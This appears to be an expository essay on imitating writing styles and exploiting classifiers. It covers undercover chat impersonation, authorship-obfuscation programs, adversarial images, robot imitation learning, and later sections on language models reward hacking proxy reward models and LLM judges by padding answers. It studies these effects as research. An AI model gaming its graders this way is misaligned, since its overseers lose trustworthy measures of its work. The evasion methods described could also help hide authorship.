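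"Amina" also differed from McCarthy in that she wasn't a real person whose habits MacMaster could copy, so he had to write as he imagined such a woman would. Ford (2022), in *Gender Disguise and Linguistic Identity Performance in Online Writings*, compared the blog with large samples of writing by male and female bloggers. On some features "Amina" was closer to the men, on others to the women, and on the rest she didn't clearly match either.

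### Does deception have a style?

Afroz and colleagues noticed that features used to detect lying could also detect disguised writing fairly well, and inferred that hiding one's style changes language in some of the same ways as lying. If so, a single detector might work on hoax blogs, fake reviews and disguised essays. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) reviewed the research in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* and found no evidence that deception leaves a stylistic trace independent of topic.

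Gröndahl and Asokan mainly argue that studies of different kinds of text find different signs of deception, and sometimes opposite ones. Five of the studies they reviewed associate deception with more first-person pronouns, and four with fewer. In one pair of experiments, liars wrote longer, simpler messages in the first and shorter, more complex ones in the second, though the second result wasn't statistically significant. To explain the conflict over pronouns, Gröndahl and Asokan suggest that someone writing a fake hotel review may say "I" a lot to sound like a real guest, or avoid it because they have no stay to describe.

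Disguised style is an odd kind of deception, because someone who describes their real neighbourhood in short sentences isn't saying anything false. The features used to detect lying probably worked partly because they include sentence length, syllables per word and pronouns, all of which changed with the assignment. Gröndahl and Asokan point out that researchers have rarely tested whether disguised style is detectable, and that the successful attempts covered only a few methods of disguise.

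The review doesn't rule out a general trace, since finding no evidence of one across badly matched studies is fairly weak evidence that none exists. But it does give reason not to assume that a detector trained on one kind of imitation will recognise another. A narrow detector may still work well for a particular target, as the 87.4% on the contest entries suggests.

### Taking over someone's side of a conversation

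When police in England and Wales find that an adult has been abusing a child through online chat, an authorised officer can take over the child's account once the child is safe. The officer continues the conversation, usually to arrange a meeting where police can arrest the offender. This means imitating that particular child in real time, for a reader who knows the child's messages and may already be suspicious.

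The linguists Tim Grant and Nicci MacLeod helped train such officers. In *Linguistic levels of identity assumption in undercover online operations* (2017), MacLeod and Grant describe an exercise in which trainees had two hours to study about thirty pages of a real victim's chat logs. They then impersonated the girl for roughly an hour while an instructor played the offender. The linguists compared conversations from before their training with others from three months later. Their analysis covers several levels of language:

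- Structure is the choice and spelling of words, along with punctuation and capital letters.
- Meaning, as they use the term, is what a speaker is doing with a message. It may state a fact, ask a question, give an instruction, make a promise, express a feeling or just acknowledge the last message.
- Interaction covers which topics a person raises, takes up or avoids, how long their turns are, and how they open and close a conversation.

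The framework they adapted, by the linguist Susan Herring, has a fourth level for social behaviour, such as how people handle conflict or status.

Before training, the officers focused almost entirely on structure, and they often imitated a stereotype of a teenager instead of the girl in the logs. They most often spelled "what" as "wot", a spelling she never used.

| Habit | The girl | Trainees before | Trainees after |
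|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling "what" in her way | 100% | 12% | 43% |
| Dropping the "g" from words ending in "-ing" | 18% | almost 90% | just under 70% |
| Using "lol" | never | five of seven trainees | one use in all the chats |

Training helped with all three habits, but the trainees had most trouble with rates and rare forms. Before training, they had noticed the girl's favourite spelling of "yes" but not that she used the standard spelling 9% of the time. Afterwards they also used the standard spelling, but their second most common spelling was still "yeh", which doesn't appear in her logs. Their versions of "no" had a similar problem. Noticing that somebody drops the "g" from "-ing" words is much easier than noticing that she does so in fewer than one case in five.

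At the level of meaning, the girl's messages usually mixed statements, questions, instructions and acknowledgements. Several trainees asked far too many questions because they needed a time, a place and a phone number, and the result resembled a police interview. Training made the mix more natural for most of them, though some still struggled.

Trainees found topic difficult for a similar reason. Before training, all but one avoided raising the sexual subjects that ran through the logs, and some declined to discuss them when the instructor brought them up. This understandable reluctance could alert an offender. Trainees also risked acting as agents provocateurs if they went beyond the logs, so they needed to know the earlier conversations well. After training they handled these subjects more consistently. They still had to introduce travel plans and meeting places, which the girl had not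 been discussing, and refuse to appear on a webcam.

The study had no control group that repeated the exercise without the linguistic training. The trainees had also impersonated the same girl once before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But the changes were largest on points the linguists had taught, so practice probably does not explain all of them.

### How often people noticed

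The instructors knew they were talking to police officers, so the exercise couldn't show whether an unsuspecting person would notice the change. Grant and MacLeod (2016), in *Assuming Identities Online*, describe an experiment that came closer to testing this. They recruited 36 people: 12 undergraduates, 12 postgraduate students of forensic linguistics and 12 trainee undercover officers. In each group of three, one person, the judge, chatted online with a second for fifteen minutes. At some point, the third person secretly took over from the second. The judge knew a switch would happen and had to say when it had happened, how confident they were, and what had revealed it.

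Each group repeated this with different amounts of preparation. In the first session, the impersonator sat facing away from the screen until the switch. In the second, they watched the other person type before taking over. Before the third, they had about a week to study transcripts of that person's earlier chats.

People without linguistic training mostly prepared by noting spelling, capital letters, abbreviations and punctuation. The postgraduates also noted how the person they were imitating handled topics and what that person used messages to do. Judges first became suspicious because of mistakes in structure, but getting the structure right wasn't enough. In the undergraduate group, 69% of the judgements mentioned timing or message length. An impersonator who has learned every spelling can still reply too slowly, or send one long message where the other person would have sent three.

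*Investigative forensic linguistics* reports that linguistic training reduced the rate at which officers were detected in a simulation from 75% to 25%. Aston University wrote this account to demonstrate the impact of its own research, and it gives no sample size. If the figures came from the twelve officers in the experiment, detections would have fallen from nine to three. That would be a large improvement, but a couple of different outcomes would change it a lot.

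A low detection rate also doesn't mean that the style matched. In the training exercise, the officers still wrote "what" the girl's way only 43% of the time. If each use were independent, they would get five in a row right about 1.5% of the time (0.43⁵), so a program that counted spellings would soon detect the difference, though a person in the middle of a conversation may miss it.

An imitation can also fool a classifier without fooling people. A classifier based on spelling and word frequencies would have detected much of what the officers improved but little of what still made the instructors suspicious. In *Assuming identities online: experimental chatlogs* (2016), Grant notes that computational research on online messages had focused overwhelmingly on these structural features. Such a classifier would detect some differences at other levels of language, because they affect the counts.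 For example, an officer who keeps trying to arrange a meeting will probably use "where", "when" and "you" too often. But if the officer could see the classifier's score, they could correct those counts by turning the questions into instructions, such as telling the other person to name a place. The score would improve, but the girl the officer was impersonating would still seem unusually interested in arranging a meeting.

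A score that covers only some levels of language therefore rewards changes at other levels only when they affect the features being counted. An officer who studies the whole transcript may pick up the girl's way of changing the subject along with her spelling, but a model trained only on the spelling score would get no reward for changing the subject as she does.

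## Software that rewrites text to mislead attribution, and classifiers retrained against it

In *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006) estimated how many words Madison would have had to change in the disputed *Federalist* papers for classifiers to attribute them to Hamilton. They accepted the usual view that Madison wrote all twelve, and imagined that he wanted to hide it.

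Their program chose the words with decision trees, which are classifiers made of yes-or-no questions about word rates. The first question in each tree uses the word that best separates the two authors and gives the rate at which the answer switches from one to the other. The program recorded the word and the rate, removed the word from the data and built the next tree. When it could use any word, half the disputed papers were still attributed to Madison after the changes. Limiting it to fairly common words worked much better, and fourteen of them were enough. The 42 changes for No. 49, a paper of 3,849 words, included six more uses of "upon", nine fewer of "on" and seven more of "to". The average over the twelve papers was 14.2 changes per thousand words.

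After these changes, support vector machines using five word lists from earlier studies attributed all twelve papers to Hamilton. The changes had less effect when the lists were longer. Average confidence that Madison was the author fell by 75% with a list of 70 words and by 99% with a list of three.

But Kacmarcik and Gamon changed only the word counts they fed into the classifiers, not the papers themselves. Adding seven uses of "to" to a table means changing one number, while adding them to an essay means writing a phrase around each one, which brings in other words that the classifier may also count. Some edits would be easy. Changing six of the sixteen uses of "on" in No. 49 to "upon" would make twelve of the 42 changes. Others would require rewriting whole sentences. The figure of 14 per thousand is therefore only a rough guide to the editing involved, and no one could check whether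 an edited paper still sounded like Madison, because there wasn't one to read.

Kacmarcik and Gamon tested their altered word counts with unmasking, a method by Moshe Koppel and Jonathan Schler. Unmasking trains a classifier to tell two groups of texts apart, removes the words that helped most, and repeats. Accuracy drops quickly if the same person wrote both groups, because only a few surface differences separate them, and slowly if two people did. When the altered counts were compared with Madison's known papers, accuracy still dropped quickly, though less sharply than before the changes, which suggests that Madison was still statistically detectable. Altering the counts of 35 words, at about 25 changes per thousand words of text, hid him better.

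### Safe, sound and sensible

A program that edits prose can easily ruin it. PAN, a series of text forensics competitions, judged obfuscation programs by three criteria that Dilworth (2026) still uses in *Occluded Oculus*. A rewritten text is safe if attribution no longer identifies its author, sound if it keeps the original meaning, and sensible if people can read and understand it.

Researchers usually measure safety by how much a classifier's accuracy drops, and the size of that drop depends on what they count as a failure. In an example by Wang, an employer tries to identify which of 17 candidates wrote an anonymous review. Translating the review into German and back moves the writer from first to third on the classifier's list. Most studies would count the translation as a success, but an employer willing to question three people would still find the writer.

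The usual measure of soundness is METEOR, a score borrowed from machine translation. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words two texts share, counting synonyms as matches and deducting for changes in word order. It takes little computation, but it can't distinguish a change of meaning from a good paraphrase that its synonym list lacks.

### Three programs that use a classifier as a guide

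Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2017), in *A4NT*, trained a neural network to rewrite one group's sentences so that they would pass as another group's. The pairs were teenage and adult bloggers, male and female bloggers, and Barack Obama and Donald Trump. The network trains against a discriminator and minimises

total loss = w₁ × style loss + w₂ × meaning loss + w₃ × fluency loss

where the w's are fixed weights. The style loss is high if the discriminator rejects the rewrite. The meaning loss is high if a second network, which rewrites in the opposite direction, would be unlikely to recover the original sentence. The fluency loss is high if a language model trained on the target group gives the rewrite a low probability.

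In classifying bloggers by age, a classifier of the same design as the one used in training had an F-measure of 88% on the original blogs and 32% on the rewrites. Guessing would give 54%, so the classifier was putting most of the rewritten blogs in the wrong group. On ten held-out classifiers, the average F-measure fell from 85% to 53%. Shetty and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the changes weren't specific to one classifier. The evidence is fairly good, but all ten were neural networks of similar kinds, and the gap between 32% and 53% suggests that part of the effect depended on the classifier's design.

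The METEOR score for these rewrites was 0.69, and many of the changes were harmless, such as replacing a teenager's "yeh" with "alas". But teenagers and adults also write about different topics, and the network learned to change the topics too. An adult's "wife" became a "crush", and "an interesting day at skool" became an interesting day "at wedding".

On the political speeches, the F-measure fell from 100% to zero, but METEOR was only 0.29 and most of the meaning was gone. Obama's "that's how our democracy works" became "that's how our horrible horrible trade deals". As a control, Shetty and colleagues trained a network of the same design only to reproduce the target's sentences, without a classifier. Rewriting the speeches with this network lowered the F-measure to 12%, so the classifier added little. For bloggers' ages, the control lowered it only from 88% to 85%, so the classifier was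 responsible for nearly all of the effect.

Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues (2019), in *A Girl Has No Name*, used an evolutionary search that needs no training. Their program, Mutant-X, makes several copies of a document and replaces 5% of the words in each with randomly chosen words of similar meaning. It also sometimes combines the first half of one copy with the second half of another. It then ranks the copies by

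fitness = 1 / [0.75 × C + 0.25 × (1 − M)]

where C is the classifier's confidence in the true author and M is the METEOR score. The five best copies go into the next round. The search stops when the classifier attributes a copy to someone else, or after 25 rounds.

In one experiment, the guide was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, using the Writeprints-Static features. Its accuracy on essays by five writers from the Extended Brennan-Greenstadt corpus fell from 87% to 23%. Over eight experiments with different guides and texts, the average drop was 37 percentage points. METEOR scores averaged 0.51, compared with 0.38 for three leading PAN programs. However, Mutant-X optimised partly for METEOR, and the researchers kept the version with the highest METEOR score from up to 100 runs, so the score isn't an independent check on meaning. Some replacements preserved the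 meaning, such as "skillful" for "talented", but others changed it. "If this is a fact" became "If this is a hunch", and a reputation management "toolbox" became a "wrench".

Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, tried to preserve meaning by restricting the edits their program, ParChoice, could make. It can make an active sentence passive, expand a contraction, swap a phrase for an equivalent from a paraphrase database, or add a misspelling that occurs in the target's writing. It combines these edits to produce many versions of each sentence, and a classifier picks the one that looks most like the target and least like the source. With five bloggers, the imitation succeeded up to 75% of the time. On the Obama and Trump speeches, ParChoice scored about 0.5 on METEOR, while A4NT scored 0.2. Human evaluators favoured ParChoice even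 more clearly.

The difference on the speeches probably comes from how each program protects meaning. In A4NT, a large enough gain in style can outweigh a loss of meaning, and Shetty and colleagues suspect that this happened because the classifier separated the two presidents so easily. ParChoice uses the classifier only to choose among sentences that are already meant to be paraphrases.

### The same rewrite, a different classifier

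Each of these programs was aimed at a particular classifier, but a writer who wants to stay anonymous rarely knows which one an investigator will use. Mahmood and colleagues therefore tested other classifiers on the essays that Mutant-X had rewritten to mislead a random forest. A support vector machine using the same features as the random forest was 90% accurate both before and after the rewriting. The accuracy of a neural network rose from 73% to 77%, and that of another support vector machine from 63% to 73%. These increases probably mean little, since the percentages fit a test set of about 30 essays, in which ten points is three essays. But the largest drop for any other classifier was 14 points, compared with 64 for the random forest.

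If Mutant-X had substantially changed the writers' styles, the support vector machine's attributions should have been affected too, because it used the same 500 or so features as the random forest. There are two likely reasons they weren't. Mutant-X stops as soon as the classifier guiding it misattributes the essay, which leaves the essay barely on the wrong side of that classifier's boundary, and its substitutions hardly affected articles, prepositions or punctuation. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of classifier. The five most important features for separating one author in a support vector machine were "by", "and", "was", "in" and "that", while the random forest's top five included the letter "a" and the digit 1. Replacing nouns and adjectives changes the letter counts but not the number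 of times "by" appears.

Haroon and colleagues wanted rewrites that would mislead unfamiliar classifiers. They guided Mutant-X with the majority vote of ten support vector machines, each trained on 30 randomly chosen features. They let the search run through all its rounds instead of stopping at the first success. For comparison, they did the same with a single support vector machine and a random forest as guides, and tested all the rewrites on eleven classifiers.

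The table shows the average share of rewritten essays that the classifiers attributed to the wrong person. The second column of percentages leaves out the guide or retrained copies of it, and the third covers only the four classifiers that used different features from the guides.

| Guide | All eleven | Without the guide | Different features | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 18% | 11% | 12% | 0.40 |
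| Random forest | 22% | 21% | 24% | 0.42 |
| Vote of ten | 38% | 35% | 34% | 0.36 |

The vote was clearly the best guide, even against classifiers that used different features, but those classifiers still identified the right author about two-thirds of the time. The percentages include essays that a classifier might have got wrong before any rewriting, so the differences between guides are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

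Haroon and colleagues think the vote worked better because it averages the boundaries of several classifiers. That is plausible, but the lower METEOR score means that these essays also changed more, and heavier editing might mislead more classifiers regardless of what guides it. Comparing rewrites at equal METEOR scores would help to separate the two explanations. Rewrites guided by groups of classifiers that disagreed more with each other transferred less well, perhaps because disagreement makes the vote's confidence a poorer signal for the search to follow.

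In these results, rewrites that misled one classifier often failed to mislead another. Rewrites guided by the single support vector machine misled that classifier 94% of the time, but misled a random forest with the same features only 1.6% of the time. Training a random forest is also partly random, and when Haroon and colleagues trained new forests, these misattributed only 28% of the essays that Mutant-X had tuned against a forest of the same kind. Attribution classifiers therefore seem to share fewer weaknesses than the AI-text detectors that Nicks and colleagues reported weakening together.

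### Noticing that a text was rewritten

A rewritten text may mislead an attribution classifier and still look odd. In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) tried to detect obfuscated text from words that don't quite fit. They used BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, to estimate how probable each word was in its context. They summarised these values for each document, either as the share of words in each probability range or as a graph that an image classifier processed. A final classifier learned to separate originals from rewrites, and different choices at each step gave 160 detectors.

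The researchers tested the detectors on essays and blogs that Mutant-X and two rule-based PAN programs had rewritten. They trained on five authors and tested on five others, and 85% to 90% of the texts were originals. The best detectors had F-measures of 92% on the essays and 77% on the blogs. On rewrites that had actually misled an attribution classifier, the best scores were 95% and 83%, probably because those texts had changed more. An earlier detector by Afroz and colleagues, which uses stylometric features to find disguised writing, scored between 49% and 71% on the same texts. It had worked much better on the manual disguises it was designed to detect.

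The paper's main result, an 87% average of the four best scores, overstates how well the detectors work, because each score belongs to the best of 160 detectors, chosen on the same texts used for the comparison. Only half of the detectors averaged above 72%. The detectors' average error rate was 7% on a 2017 PAN program that simplifies documents by fixed rules, but 72% on Mutant-X, which is guided by a classifier and was the hardest program to detect.

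Newer rewriting software may leave fewer odd words. Dilworth translated and paraphrased text, then had a language model rewrite it in the voice of an invented person, partly to smooth over the damage from the earlier steps. An investigator looking for improbable words would find fewer of them, though an AI-text detector might do better. In Dilworth's tests on versions of a single essay, the most effective step was altering the text's underlying characters in ways that readers mostly can't see. This is a clear case of classifier exploitation, since the visible prose stays almost the same. Ordinary text cleaning can undo most of these alterations.

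### Training the classifier on rewritten text

An investigator who suspects obfuscation can also run the same software on the candidates' known writing and train a classifier on the results. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues tested this in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022), using 80 training posts and 20 test posts from each of 15 bloggers. They used a random forest classifier with the Writeprints-Static features, and obfuscated the posts with Mutant-X and the rule-based simplification program from PAN 2017.

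The table gives the share of test posts for which the classifier identified the right author. Guessing would give 6.7%.

| Training posts | Original test posts | Simplified by rules | Rewritten by Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Simplified | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Simplified and Mutant-X | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| All three | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

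When the investigator knew which program the writer had used, retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, and nearly all of it for Mutant-X. Training on all three kinds of text didn't require the investigator to know whether the writer had used a program, but it was less effective against either program and lowered accuracy on ordinary posts by about ten points.

Retraining against the wrong program had mixed results. An investigator who prepared for the simplifier and met Mutant-X was more accurate than one who hadn't retrained, at 57.3% compared with 44.3%. One who prepared for Mutant-X and met the simplifier was slightly less accurate, at 48.5% compared with 50.7%. This second case doesn't support Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that training on obfuscated text always tends to help. The difference is about seven posts out of 300, so retraining may have had no effect there.

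Zhai and colleagues attribute the 13-point gain in the first case to the general benefit of noisy training data, but one might expect that alone to produce some gain in the second case as well. A difference between the programs could explain the asymmetry. Mutant-X fits its changes to the weaknesses of a particular random forest, and any forest trained on different texts will lack some of those weaknesses. The simplifier applies the same rules whatever the classifier, so replacing the classifier doesn't make its changes less effective. If this explanation is right, part of the recovery against Mutant-X came from using a different classifier and not from learning what its rewrites look like. Testing several new forests trained only on the original texts would show how large that part is.

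The experiment also ended after the investigator retrained the classifiers. They were tested on rewrites that Mutant-X had made to fool the old classifier, but a writer with access to a retrained one could run the search again. Training a model against a discriminator repeats this cycle of rewriting and retraining many times.

Gröndahl and Asokan found that retraining a classifier on rewritten sentences failed when ParChoice picked its paraphrases at random. When ParChoice or a neural program such as A4NT aimed at a particular style, the retrained classifier could again identify the source, usually with little loss of accuracy on ordinary text. A program that aims at a target tends to change an author's sentences in the same ways each time, which gives the classifier a pattern to learn, while random choices leave much less of one. Random paraphrasing therefore helps a writer who only wants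 to hide, but not one who wants to imitate someone else, because imitation requires consistently making the same stylistic choices as the target.

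## Images, robots and language-model judges: exploited classifiers outside stylometry

When Mutant-X rewrites an essay, a reader can't easily tell whether the style is now closer to another writer's or the classifier is just mislabeling it. But if a program alters a photograph of a dog until a classifier labels it a cat, anyone can see whether it now looks like a cat. Researchers can run similar checks on robots, by counting how often they complete their task, and on language-model judges, by having better judges mark the same answers.

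### Patterns that people don't notice

If the classifier is an ordinary neural network, the altered photograph will usually still look like a dog. The program works out how each pixel affects the "cat" score and adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. Together these adjustments can produce a confident wrong label, but a person sees at most faint noise. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples.

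It would be natural to conclude that the classifier is simply malfunctioning. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that it is often responding to patterns that really do distinguish cats from dogs, but that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, then

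usefulness = average of y × f(x)

usefulness under attack = average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ)

where δ can be any change from a permitted set of small ones. A robust feature is still useful under attack. A fragile feature, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust, predicts well on ordinary pictures but not after a small, well-chosen change.

Suppose a feature averages 0.5 on cats and −0.5 on dogs, so its usefulness is 0.5. If the permitted changes can shift it by at most 0.2, its usefulness under attack is 0.3, and it is robust. If they can shift it by 0.8, its usefulness under attack is −0.3, and the feature now indicates the wrong animal.

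Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features carry real information using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture very slightly so that an ordinary classifier would assign it to a different class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the pictures look mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. Ilyas and colleagues then trained new classifiers on these pictures and tested them on normal photographs. When the new classes were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat, accuracy was 43.7%. The lower figure is more convincing because a classifier that had learned from the visible shapes would have called real dogs cats, so the useful information must have come from the slight alterations.

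This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one classifier often misleads others. Classifiers trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also the easiest to mislead with examples made for the original classifier. A held-out classifier can therefore share the weaknesses of the one used in training.

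Other adversarial examples don't use any pattern in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of one trained network. Many of the Mutant-X rewrites look more like these bugs, since they usually didn't mislead newly trained random forests of the same design.

### Classifiers that produce recognisable pictures

Adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on fragile features. For each training picture, a program searches for the small change that would do the most damage, and the classifier learns from the altered version. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on x, while adversarial training minimises

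average of the highest possible loss on x + δ

A fragile feature is of little use here, because the program can reverse it at will.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a robust classifier to generate pictures. They started from random patterns with roughly the right colours for a class, then took 60 steps towards a higher score for that class, which produced recognisable pictures of the chosen object. The classifier's training had only included changes up to size 3 (the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values), but the generated pictures could move up to 40 from their starting point. Training on small attacks evidently made the classifier useful for much larger changes too. The classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, so a classifier doesn't need to be especially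 accurate to be a good target for optimisation.

Two standard measures of picture quality ranked the new method and BigGAN, then a leading image generator, in opposite orders on ImageNet. The Inception Score rewards pictures that a separate classifier labels confidently, along with variety across classes. The new method scored 259 and BigGAN 233, so the new method would have looked better if the researchers had reported only this score. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the generated pictures as a group with real ones, and lower is better. The new method got 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures are still adversarial examples in a sense, and that the confidence they produce carries over to the classifier behind the Inception Score. BigGAN was trained against a discriminator, which pushed its pictures to resemble real ones in general.

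Robust classifiers can also help a generator that already makes plausible pictures. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a diffusion model, which forms a picture by gradually removing noise, gave better results when steered by a robust classifier than by an ordinary one.

But robustness to small changes doesn't guarantee that a classifier has learned the right features. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, and it apparently came to associate horses with blue sky. Blue sky isn't part of a horse, but it is a robust feature because it is large and hard to change with faint noise. When the researchers used the classifier to turn zebras into horses, the results weren't plausible.

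### Robots judged by the wrong blocks

Irrelevant features cause more trouble when a classifier is retrained during the optimisation. In adversarial imitation learning, a robot practises a task while a discriminator learns to distinguish its camera images from those recorded when a person controlled the robot. The robot's reward is

reward = −log(1 − D)

where D is the discriminator's estimate that an image came from the human demonstrations. An image with D = 0.5 earns 0.69, and one with D = 0.01 earns only 0.01.

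In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated arm to lift a red block by imitating 100 human demonstrations. They measured success separately, giving the arm one point for each time step, out of 200, in which it had solved the task. Then they added a blue block and a green block, both irrelevant to the task.

| Training method | Red block only | With two extra blocks |
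|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discriminator | about 165 | about 30 |
| Constrained discriminator | about 155 | about 180 |

The ordinary discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in the 100 demonstrations. If they started anywhere else, it could identify the episode as the robot's, however well the robot lifted the red block. The robot did much better when the researchers removed this cue by starting the training episodes from the demonstrated positions.

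They also recorded 25 more human demonstrations and kept them out of training. The ordinary discriminator gave the original demonstrations values close to 1 but the new ones values below 0.5, as if the robot had produced them. It had learned to recognise the original recordings rather than human skill.

The constrained version uses the first ten images of each episode, taken before the arm has done anything relevant to the task. Any difference between these human and robot images must therefore be irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator can tell them apart, training pushes it in the opposite direction until it can't. This method needs examples that differ only in irrelevant ways, but not a list of every irrelevant detail.

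The problem can get worse as the robot improves. A clumsy robot is easy to recognise by its movements, but a skilled one moves much like the human operator, so the discriminator has little except irrelevant details to use. The reward then becomes less informative as the robot starts to succeed. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes a related risk that the robot may settle into states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

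Some of the robot's success didn't depend on the discriminator. Żołna and colleagues replaced it with a rule that gave every human image a reward of 1 and every robot image 0, regardless of how well the robot was doing. On the simple lifting task, the robot still earned about half as much as it did with the constrained discriminator, probably because the training also reused the human demonstrations directly.

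### True quality rises and then falls

Language models are often trained with a reward model, a classifier that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. To measure how far a reward model's score can be trusted, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised answers for the proxy's score and scored those answers with the gold model.

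The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the researcher keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score starts at zero, peaks at d = α/2β and then declines, while the proxy's score keeps rising.

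With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. The score there is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. Choosing the best of 22,000 answers gives d = 3 and a gold score of 0.75, about the same as choosing the best of six.

One of the questions in the study was "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers to choose from | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
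|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling remarks about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Scores for a single question are much noisier than the average, and the gold score here recovers at the end. But the gold model also scores the pothole higher than the sponge, and few people would agree. It is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so the experiment measures only the gap between two models.

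For reinforcement learning, the curve is R = d(α − β log d), which falls more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. These methods overoptimize even though they don't train a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues offer two main explanations for the gap between the scores. One is noise. If the proxy's score is the true score plus an independent error, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for lucky errors. With normally distributed scores,

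expected true gain = proxy gain × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true score and E that of the error. If the two are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind makes progress slower than it looks, but it can't make the true score fall.

The fall probably comes from pushing answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when the extra words no longer help. The invented classifier that adds points for every "upon" has the same fault.

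The KL penalty didn't fix this. In these experiments it had the same effect as stopping training early, since the gold score at a given distance from the original model was the same with or without it. A researcher who doesn't know where the peak is can't tell how strong the penalty should be. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

More training data for the proxy raises the peak, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the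 exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

### Measuring how often a judge is exploited

Many questions have no simple right answer, so researchers also use language models as judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. A judge marked each item as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of items met. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge for this task, and in others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, marked the same answers with the same rubrics.

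Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the rubric items the judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

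Despite the name, some of these cases would occur even if the model had not learned to exploit the judge. Answers vary from one checkpoint to the next, and a judge that makes mistakes will sometimes give new credit by accident. Once real improvement slows, these accidents also make up a larger share of the new credit. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, are stronger evidence of exploitation. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving.

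The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, gave credit for points that were only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including information, and only about 9% rewarded accuracy or leaving information out, so the model could raise its score by adding material.

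In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly, so they didn't have to rely on a panel. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by citing the relevant details out of ten. A program could list every minimal set of details that was enough to settle the decision. The true score rewarded citing relevant details and penalised citing any others.

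One flawed reward checked only whether the cited details were enough to settle the decision, so it didn't penalize citing too many. In one run, this reward ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, for instance by citing eight details where three were enough. The explanations didn't get longer in words, so a length check would have missed the padding. Training with the true score instead raised that score to 0.871 on average.

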